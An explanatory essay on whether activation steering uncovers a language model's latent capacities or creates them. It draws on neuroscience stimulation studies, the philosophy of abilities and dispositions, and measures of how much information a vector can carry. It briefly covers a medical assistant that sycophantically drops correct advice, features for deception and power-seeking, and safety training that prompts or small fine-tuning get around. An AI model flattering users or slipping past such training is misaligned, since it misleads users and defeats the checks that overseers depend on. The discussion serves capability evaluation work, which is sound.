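# What inducing a behavior by stimulating activations shows about a model's latent capacities

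## What does it mean to induce a behavior by stimulating activations?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its internal activations while it runs. A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a series of calculations to produce a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). These calculations use weights, which are fixed after training, and produce intermediate results called activations, which vary with the input. Steering changes the activations without changing the weights, usually by adding a vector (a list of numbers) of matching length.

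A steered model sometimes does something it did not do when researchers simply asked, such as solving problems it had failed. The model may already have had the ability as a latent capacity, meaning that its weights contain the mechanism but ordinary conditions do not bring it out. Or the intervention may have produced the behavior, and the model without it has no such ability. The difference matters for capability evaluations, the tests developers and governments use to try to establish what a model can do. Neuroscientists have argued over the same question for decades, because they can also make an animal act by stimulating its brain with electric current or light.

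### Adding a vector to the residual stream

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are networks built from a stack of layers. Each token position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and writes to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no computing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's initial vector, or embedding, and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. What one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, so if an experimenter adds a vector at layer 15, layer 16 receives it in the same form as everything the earlier layers wrote.

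The basic operation is

h' = h + αv

where h is the residual stream at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets the strength. In the version that *VIAS* (2026) sets out, the addition happens at every step of generation, with no change to the weights, which makes steering far cheaper than further training.

Suppose a toy stream holds three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and we add a steering vector v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1, at strength α = 5. Then αv = (3, 0, 4) and h' = (5, −1, 4.5). A unit in the next layer multiplies the three numbers by 0.5, 1 and 1, adds the results, and becomes active if the total exceeds 2. Without steering, the total is 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, and the unit stays inactive. With steering, the total is 2.5 − 1 + 4.5 = 6, so the unit becomes active and everything that depends on it receives a different input. The added vector has length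 5, while the original state has a length of about 2.3, so the intervention is larger than the state it modifies. Steering also changes the input to any other unit that uses the first or third number, whether or not the experimenter meant to affect that unit.

### Where the vector comes from

In the best-known method, researchers collect two sets of prompts that differ in the property of interest, run the model on both, record the residual stream at one layer, and subtract one set's average from the other's. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) did this with a single pair of prompts, such as one that expresses love and one that expresses hate. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used hundreds of pairs, which reduces the noise from any one pair, and added the resulting vector at every token position after the user's prompt.

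*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a medical assistant that advises a user who has fainted to go to hospital, then backs down when the user objects that it was probably stress. To counter this, an engineer writes pairs of statements. In one statement of each pair, the speaker stands by an assessment under pressure, and in the other, the speaker drops it to please the user. The engineer records the activations at the last token of each statement and averages the differences between paired statements. Adding that average to the model's activations during generation makes the assistant less likely to back down. However, two sets of prompts rarely differ in only one respect. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing among the differences that the vector can capture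 alongside the intended concept or instead of it.

A sparse autoencoder supplies vectors without a contrast chosen in advance. It is a second, simpler network that researchers train to approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large stock:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction, or "feature", and each f is the strength of that feature, which is zero most of the time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three such networks on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. Many features respond to something recognizable, including one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. To steer with a feature, researchers clamp it by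 holding f at some value c, which amounts to adding (c − f)d to the stream.

With the bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Amplifying an addition feature gave a result closer to what evaluators worry about. Templeton and colleagues showed the model a short program that multiplies 1 by 2 and asked what the program would output. The unsteered model answered 2. With the addition feature at five times its maximum, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum of its inputs.

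Researchers can also find a vector by search. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) froze the weights of the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every number slightly in the direction that improves the result, until one chosen sentence became as probable as possible. Given only that vector and a start token, GPT-2 wrote the sentence out. Recovery was nearly perfect when they added the vector in the middle of the network, scoring above 99 on BLEU, a measure of overlap between texts that runs to 100. The score fell to 34 at the embedding and below 7 just before the output. The vectors were not rare, since for 63 of 64 sentences from books, all eight random starting points led to one that worked.

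How a vector was obtained affects what its success can show. A difference of averages comes from states that the model entered while processing text, even if a large α then pushes the stream well beyond them. An optimized vector need not correspond to any such state, because the search selects for whatever produces the behavior.

### Stimulating neurons with current and with light

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) treats these interventions as the counterpart of optogenetics in neuroscience, since both test what causes a behavior, whereas recording alone finds only correlations. Microstimulation, an older technique than optogenetics, sends small pulses of current through a fine electrode in the brain to make nearby neurons fire. Its strength is timing, because the current starts and stops immediately and the pulses can approximate a normal train of impulses. *Using perturbations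 to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision* (Wurtz, 2015) describes a classic use in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure in which neurons fire before saccades, the rapid jumps of the eyes. That firing might cause the saccade or might only be a copy of a command issued elsewhere. When Schiller and Stryker stimulated these neurons in monkeys, the eyes jumped to the part of the visual field that the neurons at that site represent. However, the current cannot select among nearby neurons by type or function. Wurtz writes that it "probably activates neurons that normally are never activated together", and the areas downstream may then receive an ambiguous signal.

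Optogenetics makes chosen neurons sensitive to light. Usually, a virus carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein into a brain region, along with a genetic switch that limits which cells produce it. Light from an optical fiber then excites those cells if the protein is a channel such as channelrhodopsin-2, or silences them if it is a pump such as ArchT. Experimenters can therefore target one type of cell among its neighbors, or even the cells that were active during a particular event. Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014), in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, describe mice in which only the hippocampal cells active during fear training produced the light-sensitive channel. Shining light on those cells later made the mice freeze in a place where they had never received a shock.

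Controlling neurons with light is also limited because the light must reach enough cells, which is hard in the deep structures of a large brain. When researchers silenced part of the monkey colliculus with ArchT, a light-sensitive protein, saccades changed in the same ways as under muscimol, a drug that suppresses neurons, but by much less. Wurtz adds that all techniques of this kind, including those that use light, have the problem of unnatural combinations of active neurons to some degree.

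### Where the comparison between brains and models is weak

Researchers have access to a language model that no neuroscientist has to a brain. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher on artificial networks, notes that they can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, without noise, look up the weight of every connection, and study the same network as any other laboratory. In animals, researchers record from a limited number of neurons, cannot leave the probes in indefinitely, and find different neurons in the next animal.

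The model's fixed weights probably matter most for inferring an ability from stimulation. Removing the steering vector restores the original model. If the prompt and the random choices in sampling are held constant, an experimenter can run the model once without the vector (α = 0) and once with it (α = 5), and attribute every difference to the vector. A brain, however, changes while researchers study it. Monkeys that lost part of their primary visual cortex could not detect spots of light in the matching part of the visual field, but they recovered this ability within a month or two because other pathways had taken over. Stimulation itself can also change the brain. Ramirez and colleagues describe how to create a false memory by presenting a new stimulus to a mouse while light reactivates the cells of an older memory. Because the animal learns during such an experiment, an ability that appears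 on the hundredth stimulation may be partly a result of the previous ninety-nine. Wurtz considers the main advantage of optogenetics to be that trials with and without light can alternate within seconds. This reduces the problem, but researchers still can't repeat a trial on a brain in exactly the same state.

The two kinds of stimulation also differ in geometry. Current reaches the neurons close to the electrode. A steering vector is a direction, typically spread over many or all of the numbers in the residual stream. It is applied at a layer and token position but has no physical neighborhood. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with the weights that act on it, would not change the model's behavior. Findings about how far current spreads therefore do not carry over directly. The comparable question for a model is which other directions the vector overlaps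 with.

### Four claims that a successful intervention might support

Imagine that engineers give a model 200 sentences in a simple cipher and ask it to decode them. It gets 10 right. They add a steering vector and it gets 140 right. They might draw any of four conclusions, which make increasing demands on the evidence:

1. The output claim: the system can be driven to this output.
2. The mechanism claim: its weights, or in a brain its wiring, contain a mechanism for the behavior.
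3. The use claim: it uses that mechanism in ordinary operation.
4. The conditions claim: it would show the behavior under conditions that can actually arise.

The 140 correct answers are enough to establish the output claim, but that claim shows little about what the model knows. Subramani and colleagues could make GPT-2 produce almost any sentence they picked, which doesn't show that GPT-2 had hidden knowledge of those sentences, because the search had put the choice of sentence into the vector. They argue that the vectors do not merely store the text and that the model contributes something. That seems right, because the method fails badly when the vector is added next to the output, where little of the network is left to contribute. But the model presumably contributes its general command of English. If the engineers optimized their vector on the same 200 sentences used in the test, the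 vector may have supplied some of the answers.

If the score stays near 140 on new ciphertext, the decoding must depend on the weights, because one fixed vector cannot hold the answers to puzzles written after the engineers made it. It is harder to say whether the weights held a mechanism *for decoding*. Because αv is the same for every input, the steered model is equivalent to a slightly different model with αv built into a layer as a constant. The original weights may have held a complete routine that the vector switched on, or only parts that work together while the vector is present. Which of these counts as an ability is partly a philosophical question. Barez and colleagues accept successful steering as evidence of causal influence but not, by itself, as an explanation of the behavior, because an intervention may affect several features at once or exploit pathways that its designers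 never intended.

Even if the routine is there, the model may not use it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish information that a system represents from information that it uses. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, yet only some of those representations predict how people categorize it. Similarly, language models encode grammatical properties that their task does not require. Hu and colleagues also distinguish causal relevance from causal role, because changing a component may change the behavior without showing what the component normally does.

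*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) gives evidence that steering can induce a behavior without restoring the model's usual way of producing it. The steering vectors that worked were much larger than the natural changes in the models' activations. In a Llama model, the vector for the target task had a normalized effect of 0.824, while four other directions of equal length ranged from −0.316 to 0.085, so the direction mattered. In a Qwen model, three of the comparison directions did as well as the target vector or better. The experimenters then kept the task the same but swapped the output labels. The unsteered models used the new labels correctly, but the steering effect did not reverse. It should have reversed if the vectors had restored the models' usual way of doing the task, and what they did instead is unknown.

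Ramirez and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that tie a process to a behavior: the process and behavior occur together (correlation), blocking the process disturbs the behavior (blockade), and artificially producing the process produces the behavior (mimicry). Stimulation supplies mimicry, which shows sufficiency. All three kinds of evidence exist for the superior colliculus. Its neurons fire before saccades, blocking them with muscimol delays and distorts saccades, and stimulating them with current evokes saccades. The use claim is therefore secure, and the conditions claim is trivial because primates make two or three saccades a second. The cipher model hardly ever decodes anything when left to itself, so there is little natural behavior to correlate with the routine or to disturb by blocking it. The ten sentences it decoded without help are the obvious place to look for these two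 kinds of evidence.

Evaluators usually care most about the conditions claim. Customers of a company's chatbot cannot add vectors to its residual stream, so what matters is whether any prompt, conversation or further training available to them would get the model to decode ciphers in its answers. Templeton and colleagues drew a similar distinction when they reported features for deception and power-seeking. They warned against reading too much into the existence of these features, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. The use claim does not guarantee the conditions claim, since a model might routinely decode ciphers internally while later layers always keep the result out of its answers. Conversely, a routine that plays no part in ordinary operation might run in response to one rare phrase. For a model whose weights anyone can download,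 steering is itself one of the conditions that can arise.

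## When was the capacity there before the intervention?

A trained tennis player without a racket or court has what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) calls a general ability to serve. She also has the specific ability when she is standing at the service line with a racket and ball. To say that a steered model had a capacity all along is to credit it with a general ability that lacked only the right circumstances. But adding a vector to the model's activations is an unusual circumstance, and an experimenter who may change anything can get almost any output from almost any system. The claim that the capacity was already there therefore depends on which changes still leave the result as evidence about the model.

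### Abilities that nobody is using

Philosophers have most often explained ability with a conditional, which says that a person is able to do something if she would do it if she tried. This conditional analysis fits most everyday cases, but it has well-known counterexamples. Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to small red candies. He would take one if he tried, but he cannot bring himself to try, so he is unable to take one even though the conditional is true. The conditional can also be false when the person has the ability, as when a good golfer misses an easy putt. She tried and did not succeed, yet she surely is able to make the putt.

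The golfer case is easy to handle if we count successes over many attempts. On Romy Jaster's account, an agent has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to. The candy case is harder, and it matters for language models because developers train them not to attempt certain things.

Researchers who evaluate models mostly define capability without reference to whether the model is trying. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe what they take to be the field's working definition: a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably does X. These conditions include the wording of the prompt, the way the system samples tokens, and even how it splits text into tokens. The definition allows for the fact that a better prompt often raises a score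 without any change to the weights. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines "reliably" with a numerical threshold. It counts a problem as within a model's capability when the probability of solving it under a limited compute budget reaches that threshold, which excludes lucky guesses. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) stays closer to observed behavior and defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. That definition is useful for finding weaknesses to train away, but it mostly excludes abilities that no test condition has brought out.

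Success under some set of background conditions is too weak a test of whether a model can do a task, as Harding and Sharadin show with a simple prompt. A user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer every time without adding anything. They propose a conditional analysis instead. A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever its output is best explained as directed at X. For convenience, they call producing such output "trying", but it does not require the model to have intentions.

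They also suggest a behavioral test of whether a model is trying to do a task. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and otherwise stay the same. If 23 becomes 24, a model that is adding will change its answer, while the model that was told to output 57 will not. If the user instead asks for a random number between 50 and 60 and the model happens to produce 57, replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" will probably change the output, though it should make no difference to a model that is adding. A model can pass this test and still get its sums wrong, in which case it is trying to add and failing. Evaluators following this procedure discard outputs that were not attempts and measure success on the rest, which gives only weak evidence if few remain.

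This lets us better describe the cipher model from the previous section, which decoded 10 of 200 sentences unaided and 140 with a steering vector. Its 190 unaided failures might have been replies that ignored the cipher, such as a remark that the text looked garbled. If nearly all its real attempts succeeded, the model could already decode, and the vector only made it try more often. If the 190 were instead botched decodings, the vector improved the attempts themselves, and we need to know how. Harding and Sharadin distinguish prompting methods in the same way. Worked examples mainly get a model to try the right task, whereas asking it to reason step by step raises its chance of success once it tries.

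Whether a steering vector counts as a background condition or as a change to the model is unclear. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and parameters, so for them fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) produces a new model. Steering leaves the parameters unchanged but acts like a constant built into one layer. The choice may matter little, because their reasoning about fine-tuning should also apply to steering vectors. They accept that if a very small amount of fine-tuning produces a behavior, this is indirect evidence that the original model had the ability, and they suggest using the compute required to measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

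### Masks, mimics and finks

The philosophy of dispositions offers more precise terms for the disagreement about steering. A disposition is a property, such as fragility, that an object can have without ever displaying it. On the simplest analysis, which resembles the one for abilities, a glass is disposed to break when struck if striking it would break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) collects problem cases for this analysis. For example, a fragile glass surrounded by packing material does not break when struck. Mark Johnston called the packing a masker, and Alexander Bird called it an antidote. The glass is still fragile, but the packing blocks the process by which the blow would break it.

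David Lewis gave the reverse case. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man nearby hates styrofoam so much that he tears the dish apart if he hears it. The dish would therefore break if struck, even though it isn't disposed to break when struck. The man is a mimicker because he makes the dish behave as if it had a disposition it lacks.

Someone who calls a steered behavior a *dormant capability* is treating the vector as the removal of a mask. On this view, the model could already decode ciphers, and the vector removed something in the model or around it that stopped the result from appearing. Harding and Sharadin's example of a mask outside the model is a perfect content filter that blocks every harmful output. The model and filter together can't produce such an output, but the model itself keeps the ability. Someone who calls the behavior an *artifact* is treating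 the vector as a mimicker, which produces the output in a way that depends little on any decoding ability in the weights.

An artifact of an intervention can also be a real ability that the intervention created, as C. B. Martin's example of the electro-fink illustrates. A dead wire is attached to a device that detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes it live at that moment. Anyone who tests the wire finds a real current, but the wire was dead until the test. A steering vector could work this way if the weights hold only fragments of a decoding routine, which work together only while the vector is present. The steered model would then really decode, and would pass any test of whether its answers depend on the ciphertext, but the unsteered model would still have lacked the ability.

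Lewis handled the fink case by looking for an intrinsic property that causes the response. A live wire attached to a device that would make it go dead still counts as live, because it has free electrons and would conduct if it kept them. For a model, this means looking for the routine in the unsteered weights. He handled the mimicker case by requiring that fragile things break by a "direct and standard process", which excludes a man tearing up a dish. This requirement is harder to apply to a model, because we know how glass breaks but may not know how a model normally decodes a cipher if it hardly ever does so.

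Masks that are part of the object itself are more controversial. Packing is separate from the glass, but a model's tendency to refuse a request is in the same weights as everything else. In a similar debate about what it is to follow a rule, some philosophers had suggested that people have a disposition to follow the rule correctly, which their other dispositions sometimes mask. Handfield and Bird reply in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* that at least some of the interfering dispositions are relatively permanent and intrinsic to the person, so no straightforward disposition lies behind them. Sungho Choi rejects intrinsic finks altogether, while *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* tries to explain why some cases seem plausible and others absurd. If an object's own constitution could always count as a mask, we would have to say that a steel bar is fragile but its strength masks the fragility,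 and that any model can decode any cipher but its weights mask the capacity.

To avoid this, we need evidence that the ability and the obstacle are separate parts. Harding and Sharadin offer some for models trained with human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer and makes harmful ones rarer. This training changes the parameters little compared with earlier training, and the usual algorithms penalize large departures from the original model's outputs. A little further fine-tuning undoes the effect, and suitable prompts get around it. These findings suggest that the model can still produce harmful answers after the training.

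They admit that perfect training would be a problem for their account. If no prompt could ever get a model to attempt hate speech, most people would say that it had lost the ability, although it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Lehrer's example of the man and his candy raises the same problem. One possible repair is to require that the model have a reasonable probability of performing some action that leads to the result. A model that produces hate speech only under steering would then lack the ability when unsteered. That may be the right use of the word "ability", but it does not settle the mechanism claim, because a routine that no prompt can reach after training can still be present in the weights.

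### How much of the behavior the vector could have supplied

A typewriter reliably produces *Hamlet* if someone presses the right keys in the right order, so it satisfies the definition that asks only for some set of background conditions. Nobody credits the typewriter with the play, because the keystrokes contain the whole text. A steering vector is also an input supplied by an experimenter, so we should ask how much of the resulting behavior the vector could have contained.

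Suppose the vector has 4,096 numbers, each stored with 16 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), and the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 128,000:

- capacity of the vector: 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits
- cost of naming one token: log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits
- tokens the vector could specify: 65,536 ÷ 17 ≈ 3,900

In theory, a single vector therefore has room for several pages of arbitrary text. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much it can hold in practice in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They froze a model's weights, placed a separate adjustable vector in front of each text, and optimized that vector until the model predicted the text correctly token by token. With Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, they recovered book passages of up to 1,568 tokens with over 99 percent accuracy. The maximum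 was the same for fan fiction published after the model's release, so the model was not reciting from its training data.

Llama could have predicted some of those tokens without help. On book passages, the vector added an average of about 1,094 correct tokens to what the model got right alone. Kuratov and colleagues also tested strings of randomly chosen words, where knowing English helps little, and still recovered up to 792 tokens, with an average gain of about 623. Using the vector this way is very close to typing the words into the prompt. The vector supplied that particular list of words, rather than uncovering a latent capacity Llama had for it.

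Even so, these results fall far short of the calculated ceiling of 3,900 tokens. The gain is about 28 percent of that ceiling on books and about 16 percent on random words. The ceiling assumes that every possible setting of the 65,536 bits leads to a different text. But tiny changes to a number usually make no difference to the output, and nobody trained the model's weights to unpack the vector. The number of tokens that can be recovered also depends heavily on the model. Kuratov and colleagues could recover only 128 tokens with Pythia-2.8B, an older model, but 512 with the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), which lengthened the text a little at a time, found that just 30 to 100 directions accounted for 99 percent of the variation among the successive vectors for a text, in a space of 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions. It attributes the high capacity to how easily a model can be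 steered through attention, the operation by which one token position reads from others, rather than to a dense encoding of the text's meaning.

Both studies placed their vectors at the input, like an extra token, so the capacity they measured does not carry over exactly to a vector added halfway through the network. But it does make the worry about the cipher model reasonable. If the model's 140 correct sentences average 12 tokens each, they total 1,680 tokens, which is well below the ceiling and close to the longest text that Kuratov and colleagues recovered. The vector would also have to make the model produce the right sentence for each ciphertext, which is harder than reciting one text in order. Still, a vector optimized on the test sentences could have stored a good part of the answers.

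Testing on new sentences rules out that possibility, but the vector might still contain the cipher's rule. If the cipher moves every letter the same distance along the alphabet, there are 25 possible keys, and specifying one takes fewer than 5 bits. If it replaces each letter with an arbitrary other letter, the key takes about 88 bits. The vector could hold either key hundreds of times over. The engineers can rule this out by changing the key from one sentence to the next, or by giving it in the prompt in both the steered and unsteered runs, so that the key doesn't come from the vector.

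How the engineers obtained the vector also limits what it can contain. Suppose that instead of optimizing it, they picked one of the 34 million features that Templeton and colleagues extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet and tried it at 16 strengths. Choosing a feature takes about 25 bits, and choosing a strength takes 4. The vector still has thousands of numbers, but they come from a dictionary built without reference to ciphers. Even if the engineers searched every feature and kept the one with the best test score, their choice could convey at most 29 bits about the answers, less than two tokens' worth. That is enough for the key to the simple cipher but not for the full key to the harder one. A vector computed as the average difference in activations between two sets of prompts is similarly limited if none of the prompts contains the answers or the key. The same counting applies to vectors that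 make a base model, one trained only to predict text, solve problems it otherwise fails.

The added vector is the same for every sentence, so it cannot by itself explain why the output varies correctly from one sentence to another. By Harding and Sharadin's behavioral test, changing the ciphertext should change the decoding in the right place, and rewording the request should not change it. With an addition feature amplified, a Claude model answered 3 when a program multiplied 1 by 2, but a vector that merely favored the token "3" would produce the same answer. If the program multiplied 4 by 5 instead, a steered model that was really adding would answer 9. Passing such tests shows that the steered model computes its answers, but not that the unsteered model contained the whole computation. The wire with the electro-fink would pass too, so telling those cases apart takes experiments inside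 the network.

### If every ability needs some input

One might object that this way of counting would also count against ordinary abilities. A mathematician cannot solve a problem until someone states it. A prompt that explains the cipher also supplies information, often more than 29 bits, yet evaluators credit the model with what it does next. If every display of an ability depends on something from outside, there may be no difference between eliciting an ability and supplying it.

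Every ability needs some input, but abilities differ enormously in how much they need. A typewriter needs a keystroke for each character of *Hamlet*, while an actor who has learned the part can speak for several minutes after a single cue. An actor who needs a prompter twice in each scene still knows most of the part. We can therefore judge how much of the capacity was already there by comparing the information in the intervention with the information in the performance.

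Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, make this kind of comparison exact for fine-tuning. A model can fail at a task before training and improve with training whether the capability was latent or absent, so they measure how many bits about the task the training put into the model. The measure uses the fact that a model's loss on an answer, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that answer, equals the number of bits needed to communicate the answer to someone who has the same model. An answer takes almost no bits to communicate if the model confidently predicted it, and many if the model gave it a low probability.

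The calculation goes through the training examples in order. It records the loss on each one *before* the model trains on it, adds these losses up, and subtracts what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here EDL is the excess description length, each ℓ is the loss on one training example before the model trains on it, n is the number of training examples, and L is the trained model's average loss on held-out examples.

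Suppose two models begin by guessing on a task with yes-or-no answers, so each has a loss of 1 bit per answer. After 1,000 training examples, both have a loss of 0.1 bits per answer on new questions. If the first model's loss dropped to that level after only 10 examples, its total loss over training is 10 × 1 + 990 × 0.1 = 109 bits. Subtracting 1,000 × 0.1 leaves an EDL of 9 bits. If the second model's loss fell steadily over all 1,000 examples, its total is about 550 bits and its EDL is about 450. The second model needed about fifty times as much information to reach the same performance. The first looks much more like a model that already had the ability and needed training to identify the task.

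EDL measures only what a model learns that helps with new cases. For example, a model can memorize 1,000 coin flips, but encoding each flip takes 1 bit when the model first sees it, and each new flip after training also takes 1 bit, so the EDL is zero. EDL would also exclude the text that Kuratov and colleagues stored in their vectors, so detecting stored answers requires a separate test on new problems.

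Donoway and colleagues developed EDL for changes to a model's weights, but the definition also works when training adjusts only a steering vector. EDL would then estimate how much learning an optimized vector required. This estimate depends on the training algorithm, so a poor optimizer can give a different figure from a good one. Some of the early improvement may also come from learning the expected answer format rather than the skill. The number of examples is a poor substitute for the number of bits, because one example can settle which of many possible rules applies.

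There is no exact number of bits at which an intervention stops eliciting a capacity and starts supplying it, but most cases will not be close. If a vector that carries 29 bits leads a model to correctly decode hundreds of new sentences, each with a different key, the vector did not supply those decodings. However, we can't tell from the number of bits whether the weights already held a complete routine, since it may take very little information to connect two parts that are nearly in place.

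## Has stimulation uncovered abilities that an animal never shows?

Researchers stimulated neurons and found that female fruit flies have much of the neural machinery for a courtship display that only males perform, and that mice can keep memories that no natural reminder brings back. These findings are among the best cases for the view that stimulation can reveal an ability instead of creating one. The memory experiments have an easier starting point because mice usually show a memory soon after forming it, while a normal female fly never courts. In mice, the experimenters only had to find out whether the memory had survived.

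### Male courtship in female flies

A male fruit fly courts by following a female, tapping her, and vibrating one outstretched wing to make a song. The song has trains of short pulses and stretches of a steady hum called sine song. Later he licks her and bends his abdomen to attempt copulation. Two genes, *fruitless* and *doublesex*, make the nervous systems of males and females develop differently.

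A female fruit fly might fail to sing because she lacks the circuit for song, or because her brain never activates it. In *Sex-specific control and tuning of the pattern generator for courtship song*, Clyne and Miesenböck (2008) investigated this by making the *fruitless* neurons in the thorax and abdomen sensitive to light. Light made flies of both sexes vibrate one wing. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *What makes a fruit fly sing*, the results became clear only after the experimenters cut off the flies' heads, which contain command neurons that can interfere with mating behavior.

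The females' song differed from the males' unless the females were engineered to make the male form of the *fruitless* protein. Clyne and Miesenböck concluded that females have a song-like program that lies dormant because they lack the commands to start it. The difference in sound suggests that this program is a variant of the male one, so supplying the missing command does not reproduce the male behavior exactly.

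Rezával, Pattnaik and colleagues (2016), in *Activation of Latent Courtship Circuitry in the Brain of Drosophila Females*, found neurons in the female brain that can give such a command. A female has about 50 *doublesex* neurons in her brain and about 310 in her nerve cord. The experimenters used a combination of genetic switches to put TrpA1, a channel that excites neurons above 25°C, into the brain neurons only. They put each modified female in a small chamber with an ordinary male. At 22°C the females behaved normally and the males courted them. At 33°C the females spent about half their time courting the males, most of which tried to escape. When the females could choose between males and other females, they courted both equally.

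The experimenters then activated smaller sets of neurons to find out which ones mattered. Females courted only if the channel was present in at least four neurons per hemisphere of a cluster called pC1. Females of one strain had it in just four, and they also courted about half the time. Activating most of the neurons in either of two other clusters, pC2 and pC3, did not make females court.

The heat could have supplied very little of this behavior. A steady 33°C contains no information about where the other fly is, when to extend a wing, or how to shape a pulse of sound. The experimenters added some information by choosing which neurons to activate, but choosing four neurons does not specify a song. Most of the organization must therefore have come from the female's nervous system.

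Her behavior also depended on the right kind of input, as Harding and Sharadin's test for trying requires. Activated females did not court when alone. They courted headless males in the dark, and still courted after losing their hearing or the taste organs on their mouthparts or front legs, but they stopped if the experimenters removed their antennae, which they use to smell. The odor of methyl palmitate, a substance found on both sexes, was enough to make a solitary activated female extend her wing. Only about 20 to 30 percent of activated females courted flies of a distantly related species, *Drosophila virilis*, which lacks this substance, but about 56 percent courted *virilis* males that the experimenters had coated with it. A heat-induced twitch of the wing muscles would not depend on smell in this way.

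However, the display was incomplete. Activated females never licked their targets or bent their abdomens to copulate. Their song had a similar pitch and number of cycles per pulse to a male's, but the interval between pulses was longer. This interval differs between species and helps identify a song. The females also produced fewer and shorter bouts of sine song. Rezával and colleagues did not find the weaker song surprising, because males have additional neurons in the thorax and a differently developed muscle that contribute to singing.

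### What the flies' natural behavior adds

Weaker activation of the same neurons strengthened typical female behavior. At 27°C, females mated after about 11 minutes on average, compared with about 24 minutes at 22°C, and they attracted more courtship from males. Male behavior appeared only at higher temperatures. Rezával and colleagues suggest that pC1 neurons normally help a female respond to a courting male, and that activation "outside the physiological range" also switches on a courtship circuit further downstream. The general problem of unnatural activity therefore applies to this experiment.

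A behavior that appears only at high activation may still be natural. The review *Neural Control of Action Selection Among Innate Behaviors* (2022) describes males in which weak stimulation of some pC1 neurons causes fighting and stronger stimulation causes courtship. Males naturally do both. In females, however, nobody has found a natural signal that activates these neurons strongly enough to produce courtship.

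Rezával and colleagues suggest that females normally don't court because their pC1 neurons may be too few, less excitable, or differently connected, for example with more inhibition. These explanations have different implications for whether the ability was there all along. If inhibition holds back an otherwise complete pathway, it resembles the packing that stops a fragile glass from breaking. If females have too few neurons, the heat makes up for the missing ones by driving the others harder than usual. That would be closer to the electro-fink, the device that makes a dead wire live when someone tests it. A shortage of neurons is a serious possibility, since the same genetic method labels about four pC1 neurons per hemisphere in females and about 17 in males.

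Some of the evoked behavior may also have been aggression rather than courtship. *The neural basis for a persistent internal state in Drosophila females* (2020) reports that virgin females chased males after pC1 activation but also shoved them, which is aggressive behavior. *Cell type-specific contributions to a persistent aggressive internal state in female Drosophila* (2025) likewise reports that activating one type of pC1 neuron can induce aggression. Some of the following that looks like courtship could therefore be part of an attack, though the song is harder to explain this way.

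Females do sing during copulation. Kerwin, Yuan and von Philipsborn (2020), in *Female copulation song is modulated by seminal fluid*, recorded wing sounds from females in 97.5 percent of 200 copulations. Unlike courting males, females vibrate both wings, and their song pulses are higher in pitch and further apart. Copulation song depends on some of the same motor neurons as male song, so females may regularly use part of what Clyne and Miesenböck activated. But silencing the pC1 neurons did not affect copulation song, which suggests that the male-like song evoked through pC1 is a different behavior.

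Of the four claims a successful intervention might support, the fly experiments clearly establish the output claim, that experimenters can make females court. They give strong evidence for the mechanism claim, but only for the early steps of courtship and an altered song. They do not support the use claim, because females seem to use pC1 neurons for mating decisions and aggression instead. They also do not support the conditions claim, because no known natural situation makes a female court.

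### How researchers tag a memory

A mouse that fails a memory test may have lost the memory, or may still have it but be unable to retrieve it. The philosopher Sarah Robins describes this difference in the biologist Richard Semon's terms: the engram is the stored trace of an experience, and ecphory is the process that awakens it. An animal needs both to pass an ordinary memory test, because a reminder has to awaken the trace before the animal can act on it. Robins argues that optogenetics separates the two by letting experimenters activate the trace without the usual reminder.

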